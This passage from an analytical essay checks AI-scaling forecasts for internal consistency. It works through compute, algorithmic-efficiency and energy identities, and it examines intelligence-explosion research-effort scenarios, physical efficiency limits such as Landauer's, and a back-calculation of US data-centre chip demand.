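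If the analyst also wants training compute to grow 4.5x a year, in line with the historical trend, the growth rates become inconsistent. After five years, the scenario has nearly seven times as much training compute as its chips could perform. Better utilisation can't make up the difference, because it would have to grow 1.46x a year, and from 40% it would reach 125% in the third year. Calculating one quantity from the others, as with utilisation here, is a quick way to check whether the others are consistent.

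The error is harder to spot when a scenario includes a ratio of two quantities that the analyst has also set separately. Energy efficiency in FLOP/J is a chip's speed divided by its watts, so in the table it grows 1.4 / 1.2 = 1.17x a year. An analyst might instead take an efficiency growth rate of 1.4x a year from another source and use it to calculate power demand. Power demand would then appear to grow 2x a year instead of 2.4x, and after five years the estimate would be too low by a factor of 2.5.

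### Shares of one stock of chips

Some accounting identities are sums. For example, the chips used for training and those used for inference cannot together exceed all available chips at any moment. The growth factor of their combined number is the average of their two growth factors, weighted by their current shares.

Two growth rates can satisfy this rule for a while and then break it. In the next table, the stock of computing power grows 2.5x a year, while the part used for training starts at 30% of the stock and grows 4x a year.

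| Year | Total | Training | Left for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 1 | 250 | 120 | 130 |
| 2 | 625 | 480 | 145 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 1,920 | −357 |

Nothing looks wrong in the first two years, although inference has almost stopped growing by the second. In the third year, training needs more chips than exist, so an analyst who checked only the starting year would miss the problem.

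### Scenarios for AI research effort

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It projects AI research effort by multiplying training compute, algorithmic efficiency and inference compute, and measures this effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. Its rapid scenario includes a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind the next AI systems without needing more hardware.

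Their estimates for the coming decade are average annual growth factors, with ten-year totals in brackets:

| | Current rates | Moderate scenario (no feedback loop) | Rapid scenario (software feedback loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5x | 2.5x (10,000x) | 2.5x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 2x (1,000x) | 8x (10⁹x) |
| Inference compute | 2.5x | 2.5x (10,000x) | 2.5x (10,000x) |
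| AI research effort | ≥ 25x | ≥ 12x (≥ 10¹¹x) | ≥ 50x (≥ 10¹⁷x) |
| Human researchers | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| AI compared with human research effort | ≥ 600x faster | ≥ 300x faster | ≥ 1,000x faster |

A second table covers the decade after AI research effort catches up with that of all human researchers. In the conservative case, power constraints have stopped training runs from growing by then, and there is no feedback loop.

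| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No growth | 2x (1,000x) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x (10,000x) | 5x (10⁷x) |
| Inference compute | 2x (1,000x) | 2.5x (10,000x) |
| AI research effort | 5x (about 10⁷x) | 25x (about 10¹⁴x) |
| Human researchers | 1.04x | 1.04x |
| AI compared with human research effort | 100x faster | 600x faster |

The products in both tables are correct. The moderate scenario gives 10⁴ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10¹¹, or 12.6x a year, and the rapid one gives 10⁴ × 10⁹ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁷, or 50x a year. But the text of the paper gives 10¹⁶ for the rapid scenario, because MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply a ten-million-fold increase in effective training compute by a further millionfold increase from the feedback loop and get 10¹² instead of 10¹³. The error makes little difference to the annual rate, which is 40x in the text and 50x in the table.

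The "times faster" rows compare percentage growth rates. A quantity that grows 12.5x a year increases by 1,150%, about 290 times as much as 4%. It doubles only about 64 times as often as a quantity that grows 4% a year, so comparing doubling times gives a much smaller ratio. In the rapid scenario, comparing doubling times gives a ratio of about 100 rather than 1,000.

The scenarios for the coming decade also stay within the limit on shares, because training and inference both grow 2.5x a year and the split between them never changes. The conservative case in the second table, in which inference grows 1,000x while training stays flat, is harder to justify. If a power shortage limits all computing, inference can gain only what training gives up, which would at most double it from an even split. More efficient chips would let inference grow further, but they would let training grow too. The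 conservative case is possible only if the shortage affects single large training sites but not inference spread over many places.

### Does the product count a gain twice?

Better training can produce a smarter model, or one that is equally capable but needs less compute to run. Counting both benefits in full would count the same progress twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid this by assuming that all progress in training goes into reducing the compute needed for inference. They also assume that AI companies use all the added inference compute to run more copies of a model, rather than to run each copy for longer on a task. Under those assumptions, the three factors are separate.

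The product still depends on how much training compute can substitute for inference compute. The main text assumes that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the compute needed to run a model of a given ability. A footnote supports this partly with an experiment on a simple board game, in which 10x more training compute replaced about 15x of the compute used during play. But the same footnote derives a less favourable rate for language models. It is most efficient to increase parameters and training data by about the same factor. A model with half the parameters takes about half the compute to run, but it also needs half the data, so it takes only a quarter of the training compute. By this rule, halving inference compute requires four times the effective training compute.

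Under the second rule, only the square root of the gain in effective training compute counts towards more efficient inference. Over a decade, this reduces the moderate scenario from 10¹¹ to about 3 × 10⁷ and the rapid one from 10¹⁷ to about 3 × 10¹⁰.

Prices suggest that the better exchange rate is closer to the truth. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell 500-fold in under three years, or roughly 10x a year. Some of that came from cheaper chips: they estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.35x a year. An analyst who treated the whole price fall as an efficiency gain and multiplied it by growth in inference compute would count better chips twice. Removing the chip gains leaves about 7x a year, compared with roughly 3x under the square-root rule. But prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they are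 only indirect evidence.

The rapid scenario may also count some algorithmic gains twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse justify its extra millionfold gain by how much room algorithms have to improve. They estimate that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, and that the best possible algorithms would be far more efficient than the brain. If that room is measured from today's algorithms, it already includes the moderate scenario's 1,000x gain, so the total algorithmic gain is 10⁶ instead of 10⁹ and the final product is 10¹⁴. In a footnote, they measure the gap from a future model trained with about 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much as GPT-4. That avoids the double counting only if the ordinary gains come first and the feedback loop then produces the full millionfold gain before the decade ends.

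### Why the estimate could be too low

MacAskill and Moorhouse think their method probably underestimates the growth in AI research effort, mainly because a company could use its training gains to run fewer but smarter copies instead of more copies. It would presumably do so whenever that was more productive. Human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of players who voted on each move. A company could also use extra inference compute to give each AI researcher more time to think, instead of running more of them. This is a good argument, because extra options can't make a company's best choice worse, but nobody knows how large the benefit would be.

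They also leave out post-training enhancements, which improve a model after its initial training on large amounts of text (pretraining). Anthropic informally estimates that these enhancements contribute another 3x a year, which would raise the current growth of AI research effort from 25x to 75x.

Part of that increase would be double counting. Many post-training methods work by having the model reason for longer, which uses more inference compute per answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to a 10x increase in pretraining compute, but with a substantially higher inference cost. Chips that are being used to let each copy reason for longer cannot also run additional copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that the inputs to training complement each other, so one cannot extrapolate the gains from a single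 input over many orders of magnitude.

### When algorithmic gains depend on compute

A multiplier for algorithmic efficiency is separate from a multiplier for compute only if the algorithms would have improved just as much without the extra compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this by training small language models, with at most 29 million parameters, using designs from different periods. Transformers needed about 8 times less compute than LSTMs, an older type of network, to reach an easy target, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. The paper extrapolates these results to the scale of 2023 and estimates a total gain of 3,360x since 2012. The move to transformers (352x) and a better balance between parameters and training data (3.7x) account for the part of the gain that depends on scale, which is 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

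The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the two changes still account for most of the gain when the estimated difference in scaling between the two designs is 25% larger or smaller.

In that case, the historical rate of algorithmic progress already includes some of the benefit of growing compute. The rate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over dense transformers.

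The experiments also showed double counting among the algorithms. Multiplying the separately measured gains from several improvements gave 21.7x, but using all of them together gave only 7.9x. A rate of algorithmic progress estimated from a list of individual improvements is therefore likely to be too high.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for some of this dependence in their moderate scenario. They assume, based on recent rates, that each 10x increase in training compute comes with a 5.4x gain in algorithmic efficiency. A 10,000x increase in compute then brings an 835x gain, which they round to 1,000x. By the same rule, a decade without growth in training compute would bring no algorithmic gain, but their conservative case assumes a 10,000x gain with constant training compute. Applying the rule would cut that case's total from 10⁷ to 10³.

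That would be too strict, because researchers can still find better algorithms when compute is constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a gain of perhaps 20x over about a decade at a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP. With that figure, the conservative total would be about 20,000x. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires a roughly 600-fold increase in research effort. Their conclusion therefore still holds, but it now depends mostly on the 1,000x growth in inference compute.

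In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that growing compute has inflated estimates of algorithmic progress, but expects the effect to be small because companies probably measure that progress every few months. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the apparent gain is 3.3x. At the 2025 level of compute, the gain from the new algorithms would have been only 2.5x. The bias is modest for a single year, but repeated every year for ten years, it would compound to a factor of about 18. Davidson asks companies to publish the real figures, which could settle the question.

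Experiments at a fixed level of compute do show slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with every combination of publicly known methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12x gain and better models gave 3.7x. Since the two were mostly independent, the combined gain was about 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year. Patel and Han argue that better model designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which a test at a fixed scale cannot measure.

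Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency include improvements in data, so a scenario that multiplies them by a separate factor for data quality counts those improvements twice.

### Current estimates of algorithmic progress

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 6x a year, twice the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse use. It places AI models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on many tests, and then fits this equation:

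capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the return to compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, give an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297 / 0.168)).

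In the equation, the gains from training compute and from algorithms add up to the paper's measured rate of progress. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 4.5 = 0.25 to capability, and algorithms add the other 0.30, for a total of 0.55 a year. Because the total is fixed by measurement, attributing more of it to one source means attributing less to the other. The LLaMA 2 models have a *k* of 0.20, which implies that algorithms improve 4x a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models have a *k* of 0.12, which implies 20x. An optimist who combined the higher return to compute (0.20) with the faster algorithmic progress (20x) would get 0.90 a year, over 60% more than the measured rate.

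| Source | What the estimate covers | Annual gain | Ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9x | About 560x |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining at the growing scale of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | About 1,700x |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Pretraining | 3x | 59,000x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models | 6x (range 1–50x) | 60 million |
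| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the most efficient algorithms | 9x (range 3–40x) | 3.5 billion |

An upper bound based on the lower estimates could easily be too low. At 6x a year, algorithms would reach the moderate scenario's 1,000x gain in about four years instead of ten. The 9x estimate is higher than the rapid scenario's 8x, although it describes progress without a full software feedback loop. An analyst who treated 3x as the maximum would reject scenarios that are consistent with recent data.

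However, the 3x and 6x figures measure different things. The 6x figure is based on test scores, which reflect everything developers do to a model, including post-training. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate post-training separately at another 3x, so their equivalent of the 6x figure is about 9x. Multiplying 6x by 3x for post-training would count those gains twice. The 6x estimate is also based on the assumption that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, which the experiments with LSTMs and transformers contradict.

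Progress in pretraining may have sped up in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published a record of the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on unseen code after pretraining, where lower values mean better predictions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

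Converting a fall in log-perplexity into an efficiency factor requires knowing how much compute would have produced the same fall, so a decline 7.1 times as fast doesn't mean that algorithmic efficiency is growing 7.1 times as fast. If log-perplexity fell linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, that decline would raise the annual growth factor to the power of 7.1, and growth of 1.5x a year would become 18x.

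It is also unclear whether the faster decline will last. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the measure barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also reports concerns that a change in how the models divide text into tokens, or the small amount of test data, may have distorted the curve. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the average since late 2022, about 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the future than the recent rate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of AI capability show no matching change in trend.

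Log-perplexity also leaves out much of recent progress because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studies models whose parameters anyone can download. He estimates that among reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best such models overall. A scenario therefore needs to include progress after pretraining, either as a separate factor alongside a rate for pretraining alone or within a single rate based on test scores.

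## Energy limits on compute and efficiency growth

Every operation uses energy, so another identity ties the compute in a scenario to its energy supply:

compute (FLOP) = energy (J) × energy efficiency (FLOP/J)

Compute growth equals energy growth times efficiency growth. An analyst who chooses a path for compute and a limit on energy therefore also sets the minimum efficiency that chips must reach, even without specifying it. For example, if compute grows 1,000-fold while the energy supply can grow at most 20-fold, chips have to become at least 50 times as efficient. If they can't, the assumptions about compute and energy can't both hold.

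### Sharma's three scenarios

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates how much computing a civilisation could do with a given energy supply. It also projects the largest AI training run from 2026 to 2035. The projection starts with a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on hardware that achieves 10¹² FLOP/J after losses to cooling, data movement and idle time. This run uses 3 × 10¹⁴ J, or 83 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

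In the "Current" scenario, training compute grows 3.51x a year, the trend across twelve well-known models since 2012. In the "Better" scenario it grows 4.2x a year, a published estimate for the deep-learning era. Sharma chose the "Optimistic" rate of 10x a year to test feasibility, without a historical basis, and cites announced plans for very large data centres and chip factories as a reason to consider it.

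At 10x a year, compute for a single run grows 10⁹-fold in nine years, to 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP. If efficiency stayed at 10¹² FLOP/J, that run would need nearly 500 times the world's primary energy use in 2024 (all fuel, heat and power, before conversion losses). Sharma allows the energy for a run to grow between 100-fold and 1,000-fold, so efficiency has to rise 10⁶- to 10⁷-fold, to 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Sharma places this efficiency at or near the thermodynamic limit and calls the scenario, which pushes an assumption until it fails, a "stress test".

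The energy range matters as much as the growth rate. Sharma describes the range as consistent with the International Energy Agency's (IEA) data-centre projections, but the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by all data centres will only about double between 2025 and 2030. The range is better supported by Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which reports that the power required to train frontier models has been doubling every year. Over nine years, that would be a 512-fold increase. Energy would grow somewhat faster if training runs also became longer.

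A figure elsewhere in the paper, on computing per person in 2035, gives the same three scenarios much smaller efficiency gains of 10x, 100x and 1,000x. The last two columns of this table combine these gains with the sizes of the training runs. Sharma does not do this, so the numbers in those columns do not appear in the paper.

| Scenario | Compute growth, 2026–2035 | Efficiency growth needed if energy grows 100–1,000x | Efficiency growth in the per-person figure | Energy growth that would follow | Energy for one run |
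|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80,000x | 80–800x | 10x | 8,000x | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ J |
| Better | 400,000x | 400–4,000x | 100x | 4,000x | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ J |
| Optimistic | 10⁹x | 10⁶–10⁷x | 1,000x | 10⁶x | 3 × 10²⁰ J |

In the Optimistic scenario, a single training run would use about half of the world's 2024 primary energy, or more than two and a half times the electricity generated worldwide in 2025. Judging by the per-person figure, the scenario appears to require matching the human brain's efficiency, which Sharma estimates at between 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. Under the paper's own energy limit, it would require at least a thousand times the efficiency assumed in that figure.

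The two milder scenarios also exceed that limit, by factors of at least 8 and 4, but neither comes close to breaking a law of physics. The Current run would use about 670 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 2% of the world's electricity, which is more than all data centres used in 2025. Although Current is the slower scenario, it needs twice as much energy as Better, because Better has ten times the efficiency in the figure but only five times the compute. The caption attributes the rest of the growth in Current to more chips and longer runs, but both use more energy.

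An error in the starting figure would change the 2035 result by the same factor. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate that xAI used 310 GWh to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That is nearly four times Sharma's figure for a 2026 run. With Grok 4 as the baseline, a million-fold increase would be almost twice the world's primary energy instead of half.

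### Is the required efficiency growth realistic?

The Current scenario needs efficiency to improve at least 80x over nine years. Epoch AI found that efficiency has improved by 26% a year across a broad set of chips used for machine learning, and by 40% a year among the leading AI chips, which would give 8x and 21x over the same period. These rates suggest that the scenario would require unprecedented progress, although Sharma considers both the Current and Better scenarios feasible by 2035 if efficiency makes "substantial but not unprecedented" progress.

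By the same identity, if those trends increase energy 100–1,000x and efficiency 8–21x, they could support 800–21,000x growth in training compute, or 2.1–3.0x a year. The top of that range is below the Current scenario's 3.51x a year.

Chips can also gain efficiency by using less precise numbers. In Sharma's table, Nvidia's B200 chip performs about ten times as many operations per joule with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If developers could move all training from 16 to 4 bits without losing quality, that gain and the historical trend together would raise efficiency roughly 80–210x. This would be enough for the Current scenario near the top of the energy range, but not for the Better one. The gain from lower precision would also happen only once, and a 4-bit operation does less work than a 16-bit one, so the two kinds of FLOP are not strictly the same unit.

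In the conclusion, Sharma cites the move from Nvidia's Blackwell chips to its Rubin chips as evidence of sufficient progress. But in the paper's own table, peak 4-bit efficiency falls between the two generations, from about 4 × 10¹³ to 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, because each new chip uses about twice as much power. Sharma explains that Rubin's advantage comes from faster memory and better connections between chips, which would improve the efficiency of the whole system. That may be true, but the size of that gain then has to be measured on whole systems.

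### Landauer's limit

The ceiling in Sharma's stress test comes from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. A computer that erases one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, or about 27 °C, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J, so one joule allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

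Ordinary logic routinely erases information. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Three of the four possible inputs give 0, so once the inputs are gone, nobody can tell from a 0 which of the three produced it.

A single FLOP involves many such steps, so the limit in FLOP/J is much lower than 3.5 × 10²⁰. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit result discards at least 8 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.

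Real circuits switch many transistors for each FLOP. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, start from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, roughly a tenth of which switch in each operation. This gives about 30 switches per FLOP, but they allow for up to 3,000 because a practical chip also needs circuits to control the calculation. If each switch used only the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit, the maximum efficiency would be between about 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.

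The Optimistic scenario's efficiency of 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/J leaves enough energy for about 350 erasures per FLOP at the lower end and 35 at the upper end. Sharma writes that this range approaches or exceeds Landauer's limit under any reasonable count of bit operations. With Forethought's count of 10, however, the lower end is still 30 times below the limit, so the limit alone does not rule it out. Reliable chips need more energy than the limit requires. According to Ho and colleagues, storing a bit reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum, which would use up most or all of that margin.

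Cooling a chip would not get around Landauer's limit. The minimum energy per erasure falls with temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator that releases its heat into a room at 300 K would use as much energy as the colder chip saved. Reversible computing could avoid the limit, which does not apply to steps that erase no bits, because its circuits keep enough information to run each step backwards. Engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to use this method, and Sharma's scenario does not explain how they would do so by 2035.

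Very large estimates of the remaining room for efficiency gains can be misleading. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that current AI hardware is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, but this is the gap per token, and each token takes about 10¹² FLOP. Only a factor of 10³ to 10⁶ comes from logic gates using more energy than Landauer's minimum. Using the larger number in the identity as possible growth in FLOP/J would wrongly count the arithmetic needed to produce a token as hardware inefficiency.

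### How far conventional chips could improve

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a technology that represents bits as electric charge and loses most of that charge's energy as heat whenever a transistor switches. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient such chips could become by adding the energy that transistors use to the energy that wires use:

energy per FLOP = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

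*Q* is the energy per transistor switch, and *N* is the number of switches per FLOP. Each switch charges one wire. *C* is the wire's capacitance per metre, *L* is its average length and *V* is the supply voltage. The wires matter because shrinking a transistor reduces the energy needed to switch it, but charging a metre of wire still takes about as much energy as before.

They gave each quantity a range, such as 0.1–0.6 volts for *V*, and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Because they did not know how the quantities depend on each other, they drew the strength of the correlations at random and reversed their direction half the time. This widened the range of results. They preferred it to assuming independence, which they thought would make the estimate overconfident.

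The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J for 4-bit operations. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the 16-bit estimate is sixteen times lower, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J. That is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip. The uncertainty is large, and Ho and colleagues put the remaining room for improvement at 50x to 1,000x.

Setting every quantity in the model to its most favourable value gives about 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, some 220 times the central estimate. The simulation would almost never produce this result, because it would have to draw very favourable values for every quantity at once. Even so, the result only just reaches the bottom of the 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ FLOP/J range that Sharma's Optimistic scenario requires, and it applies to 4-bit operations and leaves out cooling and idle time. Within this model, conventional chips therefore cannot reach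 the efficiency that scenario requires, even though Landauer's limit might allow it.

The milder scenarios are closer to the limit. With Sharma's energy range, the Current scenario requires 8 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, which includes the central 16-bit estimate. The Better scenario requires 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, which is above the 16-bit estimate but just within the 4-bit one.

Other estimates leave less room for efficiency gains. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ J) per operation, or 10¹³ operations per joule. This can't be a floor for low-precision arithmetic, because the B200 already uses about 25 femtojoules per 4-bit operation at its advertised peak. If it holds for 16-bit operations, chips could become only about seven times as efficient as the H100. *Predictive first-principles simulations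 for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) assigns the range from 1 to 100 femtojoules to devices beyond digital CMOS. On that view, both of Sharma's milder scenarios would need a new kind of hardware within nine years.

How soon chips reach the efficiency limit depends on how fast they improve. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of efficiency every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement on the H100 would take about 21 years. At 40% a year, it would take about 16. A ten-year scenario that follows the historical trend therefore stays below their central estimate of the limit, and the limit matters mainly for scenarios that assume much faster progress.

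Ho and colleagues multiplied their 16-bit estimate of this ceiling by the world's primary energy use in 2021 to get a simple upper bound on a training run of roughly 10³⁵ FLOP in a year. Sharma's Optimistic run is about three times as large. Even with 4-bit arithmetic at its estimated limit, that run would take about a tenth of the world's primary energy. Ho and colleagues expect runs above 10³⁵ FLOP to require radical changes, such as a move to a form of reversible computing.

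### Power for 10,000 times as much inference

The same check applies to all the chips that run AI models. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for power limits on training runs but do not work out how much power their 10,000-fold rise in inference compute over ten years would need.

Suppose that efficiency grows 1.28x a year, close to the long-run trend that Ho and colleagues cite. Over ten years it improves 12-fold, so 10,000 times as much inference needs about 850 times as much electricity. According to the IEA figures that Our World in Data uses, AI-focused data centres consumed 155 TWh of electricity in 2025, while the world generated 31,800 TWh. Scaling up the data centres' consumption by that factor gives about 131,000 TWh, or four times what the world generated.

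The result depends heavily on the efficiency rate:

| Annual efficiency growth | Gain over ten years | Increase in power | Share of 2025 world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 10,000x | 4,900% |
| 1.26x (broad set of chips) | 10x | 990x | 480% |
| 1.28x | 12x | 850x | 410% |
| 1.4x (leading AI chips) | 29x | 350x | 170% |
| 1.7x (reaches the central CMOS estimate) | 200x | 50x | 24% |
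| 2x | 1,000x | 10x | 5% |

To keep AI at 10% of 2025 electricity, efficiency would have to grow about 1.86x a year, for a total gain of nearly 500x. That is more than twice the further improvement that Ho and colleagues expect to be possible for conventional chips at a fixed precision. Moving inference to lower precision would help, but by less than the full tenfold gain from going from 16 to 4 bits, because some inference already runs on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

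The starting figure is also uncertain, since 155 TWh covers training as well as inference. Epoch AI estimates that power use is split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If only the third used for inference counts, the 1.28x case needs 1.4 times the world's electricity instead of four times. But MacAskill and Moorhouse include companies' internal experiments in their inference figure, so two-thirds is probably a better match, which gives 2.8 times.

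Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load, including cooling and other equipment. Over a year, that would be about 260 TWh. Starting from this higher figure, the 1.28x case would need seven times the world's present electricity supply. Chips do not always run at full load, so 260 TWh overestimates their energy use. Still, none of these starting figures brings the 1.28x case below the present supply.

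Energy efficiency per AI task has improved much faster than this, by at least a factor of ten a year according to the IEA. Much of that gain comes from software that needs fewer operations for the same task. In the identity, this lowers the compute required rather than raising FLOP/J. MacAskill and Moorhouse already include such gains in their factor for algorithmic efficiency, so using them again to reduce the power requirement would count them twice.

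Higher efficiency may also increase the demand for energy. *Photons = Tokens* describes how cheaper tokens made new uses of AI affordable, so total consumption rose even as the energy per token fell. If this continues, a future with very efficient chips is also likely to have high energy use. Analysts should therefore be wary of assuming that fast efficiency gains will leave AI using only a small share of the electricity supply.

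The 10,000-fold increase is not physically impossible, but the ten-year deadline makes it very hard to reconcile with existing efficiency trends. The 131,000 TWh in the 1.28x case is about three-quarters of the world's 2024 primary energy use, and far less than the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. But AI's electricity use would have to almost double every year. It grew by 50% in 2025, while the world's total electricity generation grew by less than 3%. If AI could use only 10% of 2025 electricity and efficiency grew 1.28–1.4x a year, inference compute could grow about 240–590x over the decade. That would reduce the moderate estimate of growth in AI research effort, 10¹¹x, by a factor of 17 to 41.

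### Are physical limits too distant to matter?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reject the argument that physical limits will prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth, which they define as growth of more than 30% a year. They accept that physics must eventually stop growth, but they think the fundamental limits are too distant to bind this century. Humanity uses about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. If only fundamental limits applied, they think 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year would be feasible on this planet, enough to simulate 10¹⁷ workers at a common estimate of the brain's computing rate.

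Both authors also worked on the CMOS estimate, and the two results are compatible. Their economic paper puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at 4.4 × 10¹⁶ watts, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ J a year. Dividing 10⁴⁰ FLOP by that energy gives a required efficiency of 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. This is thousands of times lower than Forethought's version of Landauer's limit and only about 1.5 times the central 4-bit estimate for conventional chips. The 10⁴⁰ FLOP figure is much larger than the 10³⁵ FLOP in the CMOS paper mainly because it is based on nearly 3,000 times as much energy.

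The disagreement with the results above is therefore mostly about what the limits are meant to rule out. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether fundamental physics would prevent rapid growth at any point this century, and they explicitly set aside engineering limits. Sharma's scenarios and the inference calculation are restricted to power plants and chips that can be built within nine or ten years. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing limits near Landauer's as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

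Forethought estimates that chips could become about 10⁶ times as efficient and that AI could use about 10⁵ times as much energy on Earth, mostly by covering more of the planet with solar panels. Together, these would allow AI compute to grow about 10¹¹-fold, a hundred times the 10⁹-fold increase that the Optimistic scenario requires. That increase could therefore be possible in the long run but still infeasible by 2035.

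Erdil and Besiroglu are right that a distant limit is a weak objection to growth starting, but such limits might still bind later in the century. They estimate that energy use could expand about 1,000-fold. An economy that grew 30% a year without becoming more energy-efficient would reach that point in 26 years. Efficiency gains would delay it, and faster growth would bring it closer. If compute grew 10x a year, the training run in Sharma's Optimistic scenario would pass 10⁴⁰ FLOP in 2040, five years after the scenario ends.

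## Checking electricity forecasts against chip supply

Forecasters can each make a reasonable estimate for their own area, and the estimates can still add up to more than anyone could supply. In 2025, US utilities and grid operators were separately forecasting how much electricity new data centres in their areas would use. None of them had to check whether there would be enough chips for all the data centres, although the developers would all buy from the same few chip companies.

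A back-calculation tests such forecasts together. The analyst adds them up, converts the total into an input that all of them need, and compares the result with the supply of that input. For data centres, the conversion is:

chips needed = growth in electricity demand (W) ÷ electricity demand per chip (W)

The electricity demand per chip includes a share of the cooling, storage and networking. If the forecasts together require more chips than the world can make, they cannot all come true, even if nobody can tell which of them is wrong.

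### From gigawatts to chips in four steps

London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) applies this method to the United States. The consultancy wrote it for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental law group, and called the calculation a "sanity check". It took four steps:

1. The firm added up the data-centre forecasts for areas that make up 77% of the US electricity market. The total grew by 57 gigawatts (GW) over the six years from 2025 to 2030.
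2. It estimated that each new AI chip, with its share of the other equipment, would add about 1,500 watts of demand in 2025 and 1,750 watts in 2030.
3. It divided the growth in demand by the demand per chip. The US would need an average of 5.8 million new chips a year, or about 35 million in all.
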